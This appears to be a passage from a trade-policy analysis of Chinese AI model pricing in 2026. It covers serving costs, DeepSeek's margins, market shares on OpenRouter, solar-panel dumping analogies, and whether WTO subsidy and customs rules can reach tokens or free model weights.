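The host has no research to pay for, so its full cost is close to c. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 22 providers of V4-Pro in early October. By then, DeepSeek was redirecting V4-Pro requests to a newer model. One host, Ionstream, charged $0.149 per million input tokens and $1.48 per million output tokens. DeepSeek had charged $0.66 and $1.98 off-peak.

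Outsiders can use prices like these to make a rough estimate of serving costs, whereas they would need to see a panel factory's accounts to estimate its costs. Some hosts may be losing money to attract customers. But if unrelated companies can sell V4-Pro's output for less than DeepSeek did, DeepSeek's price probably didn't depend on special access to cheap computing power.

The hosts also limit what the developer can charge. Suppose competition among them brings the price in the invented example down to $0.60 per million tokens. The developer then earns $0.10 per million tokens above its serving cost, so it would have to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to recover its $100 million. MERICS's *China's AI competition strategy* notes that the profits from foreign use of Chinese models often go to the hosting platforms instead of the developers.

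### Prices in late 2026

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. Prices for the newest American models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). Prices for Opus 5.5 and Luna come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), and DeepSeek's come from Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026).

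| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Output from the two most expensive American models costs 33 times as much as DeepSeek's at peak times, but OpenAI's small model, Luna, is cheaper than DeepSeek's at any hour. During 2026, the price of DeepSeek's small model rose from $0.28 per million output tokens in April to at least $0.60 in September, while the price of OpenAI's fell from $6 in June to $0.50. DeepSeek still charges less for cached input (text the model has recently processed), at $0.003 to $0.006 per million tokens compared with Luna's $0.01.

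Not all Chinese models are cheap, either. Kimi K3's output cost $15 in August, more than GPT-6.2 Sol's does now. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 in July, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026).

Prices per token can mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same task. A research firm therefore compared the cost of running a set of benchmark tests. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reports that V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper to run on these tests than Claude Fable 5. That ratio is from August, before DeepSeek raised its prices and Anthropic cut its own, and it does not reflect how well each model did.

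### Why some Chinese models are so cheap

DeepSeek attributes its low prices mainly to design. V4.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. According to DeepSeek (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. It also needs a quarter as much fast chip memory to store text it has already processed.

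The price changes in September fit this explanation. DeepSeek cut its off-peak price for cached input by 57%, for new input by 32% and for output by 9%. The largest cut was for cached input, where the new design saved the most memory.

Thin profit margins seem to explain much less, at least at DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business aims to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, revenue would be six times depreciation, which implies a gross margin of about 83%. *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* cites unnamed sources who put the API's actual gross margin at 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026. An industry insider had told the Global Times in June that DeepSeek's price was close to its electricity cost. These two claims can hardly both be true. The reported margin is more specific and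 matches Liang's target.

DeepSeek's gross margin across its whole business was 44.6%, presumably held down by its free chatbot. OpenAI's was 39% in the first quarter, and Anthropic expected 63% for 2026. If Anthropic accepted DeepSeek's overall margin, its prices would fall by about a third. That would close only a small part of the 33-fold price gap, so most of the gap must come from the cost of serving the models.

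Despite its high gross margin, DeepSeek reportedly did not cover its full costs in those seven months, losing 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million yuan ($71 million). At the same prices and API margin, about 860 million yuan in extra API sales would have covered the loss. According to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*, its revenue was running at $1 billion a year by September. That rate equals almost 4 billion yuan over seven months.

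But DeepSeek's costs are rising too. It spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure between January and July, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025. 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) cautions against subtracting this spending from revenue to estimate the loss. Part of the money bought machines that will be used for years. An investigator would probably find sales below full cost from January to July, but might not in the following months.

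Subsidies may lower serving costs, but cheap electricity can't explain much of the gap. If power is 3% of the cost of a server, halving the electricity bill saves less than 2%. The saving is larger for Chinese chips, which use more power. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, emphasise cheap capital instead. They argue that capital controls keep household savings in state-owned banks, where Beijing can direct them to favoured industries. This could help developers buy chips and survive losses, but it doesn't explain why independent hosts sell the same models so cheaply.

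Limited hardware has pushed prices in both directions. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that American export controls forced DeepSeek to get more out of weaker chips. But scarcity also makes computing power more expensive. In April DeepSeek said that a lack of high-end computing power limited V4-Pro's service, and it charged 12 times as much for V4-Pro's output as for V4-Flash's. It expected to cut the price substantially once Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems arrived later in the year.

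Distillation mainly lowers F, but it can also lower c by making a small model good enough to replace a larger one. Kotasthane and colleagues mention that Kimi K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. This may be a sign of distillation, but it isn't proof, because models can also pick up such statements from text on the internet. Distillation would help the exporter in a dumping case, because investigators add up what the company itself spent. A developer that saved on research by copying a rival would have a lower full cost and therefore a smaller dumping margin.

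Some companies also have commercial reasons to charge little or nothing. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said open models increase demand for it. For Alibaba, the cost of training Qwen is partly a marketing expense. Moonshot has no comparable cloud business, but its founder, Yang Zhilin, has said open weights help it find customers who build their own products on its models. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) quotes analysts who described the discounts within China as a land grab for market share.

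This motive most resembles the strategy that the House committee chairmen allege, in which developers win foreign customers first and charge them later. Kotasthane and colleagues predict that China may start restricting open releases around late 2028, once enough users depend on them. Developers could then charge more for new models, but customers could keep running the weights they had downloaded.

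### What the $294,000 figure leaves out

In 2025 DeepSeek reported in the journal Nature that training R1 had cost $294,000, using 512 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure has contributed a lot to DeepSeek's reputation for cheap training. Kotasthane and colleagues compare it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American developers reportedly spend.

The $294,000 covers only the last stage, in which DeepSeek taught an existing model, V3, to reason through problems. It is based on a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. By its own estimate, DeepSeek had already spent about $5.6 million on V3's final training run. Neither figure includes salaries, earlier experiments or the full cost of buying the chips.

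These omissions would matter a great deal in a dumping case. With F at $294,000 instead of $100 million, the full cost in the invented example would be barely above $0.50 at 100 trillion tokens, so almost any price above the serving cost would cover it. DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) on infrastructure in seven months, which gives a better sense of its scale, although that figure includes machines that serve customers.

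Chinese developers may still spend much less on training than American ones. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) puts the cost of leading Chinese models at roughly a tenth that of American ones. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, gives a similar ratio but adds that the Chinese models are six to nine months behind. Part of the saving probably comes from that delay, because a developer that knows which methods worked elsewhere can skip many failed experiments.

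### Factory learning and better algorithms

Solar manufacturers cut costs partly by learning, as they made more panels, to waste less material and run their production lines faster. Competitors picked up some of this knowledge, but much of it stayed with the engineers who had run the lines.

Better AI designs can spread much faster. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash's weights under a licence that allows commercial use, so competitors can examine the model and copy what saves money. The analyst Kevin Xu, whom Kotasthane and colleagues cite, argues that Chinese developers save money by building on each other's releases. American developers that keep their work secret have to solve many of the same problems separately.

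This weakens one possible defence of selling below cost. A panel maker might accept early losses because it learns to make panels more cheaply as it produces more of them. An AI developer learns something from serving customers, such as how to keep its chips busy, but it gets many of its largest savings from research. It can make those savings without selling more tokens, and if it publishes the results, its competitors benefit too. A government that subsidises open research therefore also helps foreign developers.

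Closed developers can keep their cost-saving methods secret for longer than open developers can. According to Woolf, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power to serve than Opus 5, and it cut the price by 20%. Rivals can't download Opus 5.5 to find out how Anthropic reduced the computing power it needs.

In any case, customers have benefited quickly from falling costs. Woolf cites figures from the software company Vercel indicating that the average token cost 43% as much in October 2026 as in April. Chinese solar panel prices took two years, from 2022 to 2024, to fall by a similar percentage. Some of the drop in token costs may be due to customers switching to cheaper models.

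### Whether a surplus can form when chips are scarce

Kotasthane and colleagues argue that China already has too much capacity for running models, because older chips can handle routine requests. But they also report pressure on Chinese cloud providers to raise prices, which would be strange in a general glut. DeepSeek more than quadrupled V4-Pro's peak price in August, which a company with idle high-end chips would be unlikely to do. Its off-peak discount suggests that machines stand idle at night, but idle time at night isn't enough to show overcapacity, because the business can still cover its costs over the whole day.

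More efficient models could create a surplus even if no new chips arrived. If a new design halves the computing needed for each token, the same chips can produce twice as many tokens, and older chips with little memory may become useful again. Demand has kept up so far. Total spending through Vercel rose while the cost per token fell to 43% of its earlier level, so customers must have bought more than twice as many tokens.

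Another kind of surplus can arise even when every chip is busy, because several developers may pay for the same research. Chinese developers had registered 820 language models with the internet regulator by early 2026. Suppose that five developers each spend $100 million on nearly identical models and divide a market of 200 trillion tokens equally. Each sells only 40 trillion tokens, so its full cost is $3.00 per million, of which $2.50 covers the $100 million. If competition lowers the price to $1.00, each loses $80 million, although a single developer serving the whole market at that price would break even.

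A chip shortage doesn't prevent such losses and may increase them, since the developers must also bid against each other for computing power. Closures may not raise prices much either. A closed panel factory's output leaves the market, but when an open-weight developer fails, its rented chips go to other customers, and independent hosts can keep selling its last model for little more than the cost of running it.

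## How cheap models affect rival developers and users

Cheap Chinese models have hurt sellers of similar models, including other Chinese companies, more clearly than the leading American developers. Those American developers have lost share on the one service with good public data, but their revenue has grown fast. Companies that build products on AI models have gained, as solar installers did from cheap panels. Chinese developers began raising prices in 2026, although customers who have downloaded a model can keep using it.

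### The panel makers and installers of AI

Developers that train models are in a similar position to solar panel makers, since they have to compete with cheap imports. Companies that build products with models, such as Airbnb with its chatbot, resemble solar installers, as do independent hosts that run other developers' models. American solar duties hurt installers much more than they helped manufacturers, so protecting AI developers could also be expensive for the companies that buy from them.

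Google and Alibaba train models, but they also rent out computers and sell finished products, and those businesses benefit when models get cheaper. Share prices when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave a rough comparison between companies with such businesses and those that mainly develop models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that between 15 and 17 July the shares of Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers with little other business, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%, while Alibaba's fell by 0.7% and Tencent's by 1.3%. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, though these trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may not be very informative. Other news also moved markets on those days, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so Kimi K3 cannot explain all of these losses.

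American open-weight models have also done badly, since nobody can undercut a free product. The House committees found that the best American one ranked tenth among open-weight models, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers that used a single family of models, 22.0% used Alibaba's Qwen, 1.9% used Google's Gemma and 0.7% used OpenAI's GPT-OSS. But Google and OpenAI earn their money elsewhere, so losing these users costs them much less than losing panel customers cost SolarWorld.

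### How many companies use Chinese models

The best-known figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one connection. According to OODA Loop, Chinese models processed nearly 60% of the tokens that American companies used there in July 2026. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports a peak of 63% in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

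Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that OpenRouter carries about 2% of the world's tokens, and think it over-represents developers and sophisticated users. A company that buys only Claude has little reason to use a service for comparing models, so OpenRouter probably overstates the Chinese share of American business use. But it also misses companies that download a model and run it themselves.

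Chinese models are popular with OpenRouter's customers worldwide too. In the week to 22 November 2026, the six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But Yicai notes that Chinese developers have had trouble turning this traffic into revenue.

Download counts cover companies that run models themselves. The House committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website in the preceding year. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that total downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models by August 2025, and that the lead exceeded 400 million by March 2026. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company might download a model ten times and abandon it, or download it once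 and serve millions of customers with it.

According to the House inquiry, Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on computers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The inquiry also covers Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

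DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. It told the committees that replacing one of these models, built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees used the six-month estimate to warn of dependence, but DoorDash's full answer suggests that most of its uses create very little dependence.

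Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the Chinese developers' best-known American users, had not paid any of those developers, so official trade statistics would show no import. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how common such use is.

### Whether free models starve frontier research

The main argument for treating cheap models as a threat is that they cut the profits that fund rivals' research. Kotasthane and colleagues call this undermining the opponent's business model. A free model only has to be good enough for most commercial work. Hosts then offer it for little more than the cost of running it, and closed developers must cut prices or lose customers. With less money for research, their lead shrinks, and customers have even less reason to pay extra.

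Suppose a developer sells 100 trillion tokens at $10 per million, and serving them costs $4 per million. That leaves $600 million for research and other costs. If competition lowers the price to $7, the same sales leave $300 million, and the developer would have to sell twice as many tokens to get back to $600 million. How much it loses therefore depends on how much demand grows as prices fall.

Taboga's estimates for OpenRouter show how fast it has grown. The figures for American developers cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

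| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed American models (trillions) | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Almost all of the loss of share occurred in the first half of 2026, when use of the American models nearly tripled. Western solar panel makers had no comparable growth in 2011 and 2012, when many of them failed.

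Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic also grew after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion at the end of February 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), up from about $6 billion at the end of 2024, just before the release. Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion to $14 billion over roughly the same period. About two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Subscribers pay for a finished product with saved conversations and connected tools, which model weights alone do not replace.

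These revenue figures are inconclusive because they predate most of the shift on OpenRouter. They also don't show how much the companies would have earned without Chinese competition. *Flooding the AI Frontier*, by an AI entrepreneur who writes as bturtel, argues that American prices would probably be higher without that competition. That seems right for small models at least, since OpenAI cut the price of its own steeply in 2026.

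Customers still pay a large premium for the best models. In April 2026 Anthropic had 12.3% of OpenRouter's tokens but 46.3% of spending, while Qwen had 12.7% of tokens and 4.6% of spending, according to Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026). Codesota estimated spending from current average prices, so the spending shares are approximate, but the gap is large enough that even a sizeable error would not change the conclusion.

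Anthropic and OpenAI can charge a premium over Moonshot only while their models are more capable. At release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on a composite of capability tests, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $5,631 with Fable 5, so customers who chose Fable 5 paid more than twice as much for a fairly small advantage. Both American companies have since released better models and still charge much more for the best ones than Moonshot charged for Kimi K3.

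So far, Chinese competition has lowered prices mostly where Chinese models are good enough. It has not visibly deprived American research of funding, which investors continue to provide. If they stopped, OpenAI and Anthropic would be more exposed than Google, which can pay for research out of its advertising business. The argument that Chinese competition deprives American research of funding would become much stronger if a free model matched the best closed ones for a year or more.

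### Who gains from cheap models

The savings can be large for a small company. Lindy, a start-up that makes an AI assistant, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Taboga cites an estimate, based on 2025 data, that wider use of open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the world's AI economy. Much of that would be a transfer from developers of closed models to their customers, but customers would also use AI for work that was previously too expensive.

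Start-ups also save the cost of training a model from scratch. Anysphere began with Moonshot's model, trained it further for programming and sold the result under its own name. Without an open model, it would have had to train its own or rely on developers that compete with it in coding tools.

Hosts gain customers, though competition among them limits their profits. OpenRouter takes a small fee on the tokens it resells. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that its annualised revenue reached $140 million in July, even though cheaper Chinese models had reduced what it earned per token by about 60%.

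Chip suppliers have also benefited. Nvidia's shares fell 17% when DeepSeek's R1 seemed to show that AI needed fewer chips. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue then grew from $44 billion to $82 billion between April 2025 and April 2026, because cheaper tokens led customers to use far more of them. Makers of solar inverters similarly benefited while panel makers were losing billions.

Open-source software has followed the same pattern since the 1990s. Free web servers and operating systems took sales from companies selling equivalent products, but Microsoft and Amazon later made money by running free software for their cloud customers. Taboga concludes that open models redistribute profits within the industry without eliminating them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly predicts that profits will move to the interfaces customers use and the data those interfaces store. Cheap models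 are a greater threat to developers without a business of this kind.

### Losses and exits in China

China's AI price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek priced its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens. Within weeks, ByteDance and Alibaba were charging less than that for some models, and Baidu was offering two for free. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have been the benchmark for the Chinese market since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to DeepSeek.

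Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose their losses when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2024 Zhipu lost about 3 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million, and MiniMax lost $465 million on revenue of about $31 million. Nearly half of MiniMax's loss came from accounting adjustments, mainly changes in the value of shares held by its early investors. The clearest sign of the price war is Zhipu's gross margin on cloud services, which fell from 76% in 2022 to around zero in the first half of 2025.

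These losses are much larger relative to revenue than the solar companies' losses, but they have a different cause. In 2024 Zhipu spent seven times its revenue on research and development. Its overall gross margin was still 56%, because most of its customers paid it to install models on their own computers. Many polysilicon makers lost money on every tonne, whereas Zhipu could in principle become profitable by selling more, if it could keep up with its rivals without spending more on research.

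Investors have been willing to wait. MiniMax raised $619 million in its listing, according to Luong. Soon after Kimi K3 appeared, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, compared with annualised revenue of $300 million in June.

Other developers have stopped competing to build the leading models. In early 2025, 01.AI stopped training very large models and began building products on DeepSeek's. Baichuan, another prominent start-up, narrowed its work to medicine. Both made these changes within about two years of being founded, whereas many solar companies have kept idle factories through three years of losses.

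Kotasthane and colleagues see a trend towards a few survivors, but no company has led for long. Tunguz, a technology investor, reports that DeepSeek led early among open models on OpenRouter, then lost the lead to MiniMax and Kimi in late 2025 and early 2026, and that models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent later overtook those. By November DeepSeek was first again. Xiaomi makes phones and cars, and Tencent runs games and social networks, so both can pay for model development out of other profits. Start-ups that compete with them may find it harder to survive than one would expect from the number of popular Chinese models.

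### Whether price rises follow

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China committees expect cheap models to become "costly to depend on", and some terms have already become less generous. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% in February 2026. Kimi K3 costs five times as much per token as K2.5 did in January, and DeepSeek raised its prices in August. The committees also point to stricter licences for large commercial users, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

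Higher prices may have causes other than dependence. Kimi K3 is much larger and more capable than K2.5, so it costs more to run. Moonshot also lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and paused new subscriptions within days of the launch. If it were exploiting customers who had nowhere else to go, it would have had little reason to turn new ones away.

The solar industry's history only partly supports the chairmen's prediction. Low prices helped Chinese manufacturers take over most of the market, but panel prices kept falling afterwards, and the polysilicon makers' joint price rise did not last. No single company dominated, so each had a reason to undercut the others. Chinese AI developers are in much the same position today.

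Released weights also limit how much a developer can charge for a new model. Suppose a downloaded model saves a delivery company $100,000 a month and costs $10,000 to run, for a net gain of $90,000. If a new model would save it $130,000 a month, the company will pay at most $40,000 a month for it, because at any higher price it would do better to keep the old one.

This limit loosens as models improve. If a later model saves the company $300,000 a month, its developer could charge up to $210,000 unless a rival offered something similar. An old model therefore protects customers from a sudden price rise, but after a few years they would have to rely on competition among developers. Nobody can take back the old model's file, but a shortage of computing power could make it more expensive to run.

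Kotasthane and colleagues name three conditions that could lead Beijing to restrict new releases. The Chinese market would have to consolidate, foreign users would have to become locked in, and free models would have to push American prices down most of the way they could. There are signs of consolidation and lower American prices, but little evidence of lock-in.

### When early market share would last

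Early popularity is most valuable when a product becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, model two countries whose firms sell competing products of this kind. The price that buyers will pay for the imported product is:

p = a + r − (1 − b)q − mQ

Here q is sales of the import and Q is sales of the domestic product. Baseline demand is a, and r is the value that research adds to the import. The network effect, b, ranges from zero to just below one. The term m measures how easily one product replaces the other, from zero for unrelated products to one for identical products.

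A seller normally has to lower its price to sell more. With a network effect, each sale also makes the product more valuable to other buyers, so the seller can lower its price by less. Before the rival responds or research spending changes, this multiplies any change's effect on sales by 1 ÷ (1 − b). A subsidy that would otherwise add 100 units of sales adds 111 if b is 0.1, and 200 if b is 0.5.

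Even with the multiplier, the extra sales disappear without the subsidy, because the model covers a single period. Early market share would last only if past use kept making the product more valuable and rivals could not offer the same benefit. Qwen meets the first condition to some extent. Luong counted more than 100,000 models that others had derived from it, and someone who has adapted one version may find the next version easier to adopt than a rival's model.

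The second condition is harder to meet. Much of the software for running and adapting open models works with many model families, so a larger community around Qwen also helps its rivals. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that buyers on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one string of text. Borri and colleagues found that 70% of OpenRouter accounts used at least two providers. Among ordinary users, 82% of the 170 people surveyed by *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used two or more chat models.

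Customers find it harder to leave a service that stores their conversations, manages their passwords and connects to their other software. American companies now run most of the services that Western customers use this way. ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, are therefore more likely to keep their early market share than a downloadable Chinese model is. Chinese developers could gain the same advantage if foreign customers moved to their agents and cloud services.

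In Hashimzade and Sun's model, whether a contest between governments helps or hurts also depends on how similar the products are and how strong the network effect is. Each government subsidises its own firm's research, and the importing country can tax the foreign firm's sales. Each research subsidy gives the other government a reason to increase its own. In the numerical examples with moderately similar products (m = 0.25), the importing country gains and the exporting country loses, and their combined welfare falls unless the network effect is strong. In those with nearly unrelated products (m = 0.01), both countries gain if the network effect is strong enough, and the importing country may do best by subsidising imports instead of taxing them.

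Hashimzade and Sun chose these values for illustration, and nobody has estimated them for AI. But general-purpose models are close substitutes for customers who can switch between them, so a subsidy contest over such models would probably shift gains from one country to the other. Both countries would be more likely to gain from specialised models that complement each other.

### Countries without a frontier developer

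Most countries have no leading AI developer to protect, so they gain from cheap models as buyers and lose little as producers, much like Spain in the study of electric car tariffs. The case for openness is even stronger for AI than for electric cars, because a tariff cannot take a share of a foreign developer's profit on a model that is free.

Free weights also let a country adapt a model to its own languages without paying for the original training. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, used Qwen in 2025 as the base for a model for Southeast Asian languages. But running such a model still takes chips, electricity and skilled staff, and a country that lacks them may have to buy a finished service from an American or Chinese company.

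Kotasthane and colleagues see an opportunity for Indian companies to add AI to their products cheaply, but also a risk that they will come to depend on foreign technology whose terms can change. The paper recommends using both American and Chinese models while building Indian strength in applications, industrial data and adapting models to particular fields. Testing and maintaining several models would cost companies more than committing to one supplier, but they could switch if Beijing restricted new releases or if Washington penalised companies that use Chinese AI, as Treasury Secretary Bessent has suggested it might.

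## Whether trade law can reach an AI model

Countervailing duties can apply to an AI server but not, under current rules, to a model that a foreign company sells by the token. A model offered as a free download is even harder to cover, because it has no price on which to charge a duty. The WTO's subsidies agreement covers only goods, and its services agreement has no detailed rules on subsidies. Governments can act against foreign services in other ways, but most of these require the company to have revenue, offices or assets that the government can reach.

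### A server, a token and a free download

Suppose a state-backed Chinese company exports servers, sells tokens from a data centre in China, and gives away its model's weights.

| | Server in a container | Tokens sold from abroad | Free weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or service | good | almost certainly a service | unsettled |
| Does customs see it? | yes | no | only if it arrives on a disk |
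| Price for a duty | declared value | the customer's bill | zero |
| Domestic industry | server makers | developers, perhaps also hosts | open-weight developers |

Customs can charge a duty on a server's declared value, much as it does with a car. Many countries charge no ordinary tariff on servers under the WTO's Information Technology Agreement, but they can still impose countervailing duties. A server's origin would be harder to determine, as it was for solar panels, because one server may contain Taiwanese processors, Korean memory and Chinese power supplies.

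A duty on servers could also backfire. If servers accounted for 60% of the cost of producing tokens, a 10% duty would raise the cost of tokens from domestic data centres by 6%, while tokens from abroad would still enter duty-free. The United States, at least, seems to want to import the hardware. *Opening Statement by Ambassador Greer Before the Senate Finance Committee* (Greer, 2026) listed AI chips among the imports that help American industry expand. In January 2026 the government put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips but exempted those for American data centres.

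Selling an AI model's output from abroad resembles giving legal advice by telephone. A customer in Paris sends text to a computer in Hangzhou and gets text back, and no one files a customs declaration. The customer's bill shows a price from which a duty could be calculated, but countervailing duties apply only to imported goods.

Even if the law covered tokens, somebody would have to bring a case. Unless the US Commerce Department opens one itself, the producers supporting a petition must account for at least 25% of domestic output, and for more than half of the output of producers that either support or oppose it. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's market share in April was 12% by tokens but 46% by spending, so the choice of measure could determine whether a petition qualified. American hosts that run Chinese models might also count as domestic producers, and they would probably oppose the petition.

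The legal status of downloaded weights is less clear. Customs authorities treat software on a disk as a good, but a 1984 international decision lets them value the disk alone. If a company imported a model that cost $100 million to train on a $100 drive, it could therefore owe duty on only the $100.

In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), an American court ruled that the International Trade Commission's power over imported "articles" covers only material things. A company in Pakistan had designed dental aligners and sent the digital models to Texas, where an affiliate printed them, and the commission had tried to block the transmissions as imports that infringed patents. The countervailing duty law refers to "merchandise", not "articles", but a duty on downloads would invite much the same objection. The ruling also weakens Bessent's comparison with counterfeit goods, because customs officers can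 seize a fake handbag but not a download.

Even if the law treated a download as a good, the usual duty formula would not work for a free model. A 17% duty on a price of zero is zero, and investigators cannot calculate a subsidy rate without sales to divide the benefit by. They could charge a fixed amount per copy instead. A benefit of $100 million spread over a million downloads comes to $100 per copy, but a host could pay once and then serve the whole country, because nothing crosses the border after the weights arrive if an American data centre runs the model for American customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services already help these models spread.

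### Why services have no subsidy rules

Article XV of the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995, recognises that subsidies can distort trade in services. It requires members to negotiate rules on them, including whether countervailing measures would be appropriate. Until members agree on those rules, a government that thinks another member's subsidy harms it can request consultations, and the other member must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

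Article XV set no deadline, and the negotiations have produced almost nothing. *Learning by Not Doing* (Sauvé and Soprana, 2015) argues that governments mainly want to keep their freedom to subsidise. Of the almost 120 members that had made commitments that applied across service sectors, more than a third had reserved some freedom over subsidies.

Members also could not agree on what a services subsidy was. APEC's *Subsidies in the GATS* (2006) shows that, a decade into the talks, ministers were still asking for a "possible working definition". Chile had suggested that monopoly rights and restrictive practices could work like subsidies, but most governments did not want a definition that might cover their domestic regulations. Members had little data on services subsidies, partly because many prefer tax breaks to grants.

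GATS restricts some subsidies indirectly. If a country has promised to treat foreign suppliers in a sector no less favourably than domestic ones, it may break that promise by reserving a subsidy for domestic companies. This could help a foreign developer claim a share of the host country's computing vouchers, but it wouldn't help a domestic developer that faces subsidised competition from abroad.

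There is little sign of new negotiations on services subsidies. The WTO's *Services bodies discuss digital payments, LDC participation and trade trends* (2026) summarises meetings held from 30 November to 4 December and doesn't list subsidies among the main topics.

### The end of the ban on digital customs duties

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they normally renewed this e-commerce moratorium about every two years. At the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the United States wanted to extend it for nearly five years, but Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two (Jose, 2026, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*). They did not agree, and the moratorium expired. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) calls this the first expiry since 1998, but Jose records earlier lapses, after failed conferences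 in 1999 and 2003, and says members later restored the moratorium.

Some governments have since renewed the promise among themselves. A group of 67 members decided to put into effect a separate e-commerce agreement that includes a permanent ban on these duties. A coalition of 23 members, which may overlap with that group, began a similar arrangement on 8 May. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension.

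The status of the 67-member agreement is in dispute. In July the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned it, while Singapore and China defended it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the United States objected when the WTO's director-general agreed to act as the agreement's depositary, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the same meeting ended without a decision on the moratorium. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

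The moratorium's expiry matters less for subsidised AI than it may seem. The moratorium was a political promise that members could not enforce through WTO disputes. Without it, a country can charge an ordinary customs duty on downloads, but WTO rules generally require it to treat all foreign suppliers alike, unless an exception such as national security applies. A percentage duty would fall most heavily on American developers, which charge the highest prices, and would collect nothing on free Chinese weights. The United States therefore has a good reason to want a permanent ban on such duties.

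Members never settled what the moratorium covered either. Some developing countries thought it covered only the transmission, and that they could therefore charge duties on the content. Indonesia created a tariff category for software and other digital goods in 2018 but set the duty at zero. It has since promised the United States to remove the category.

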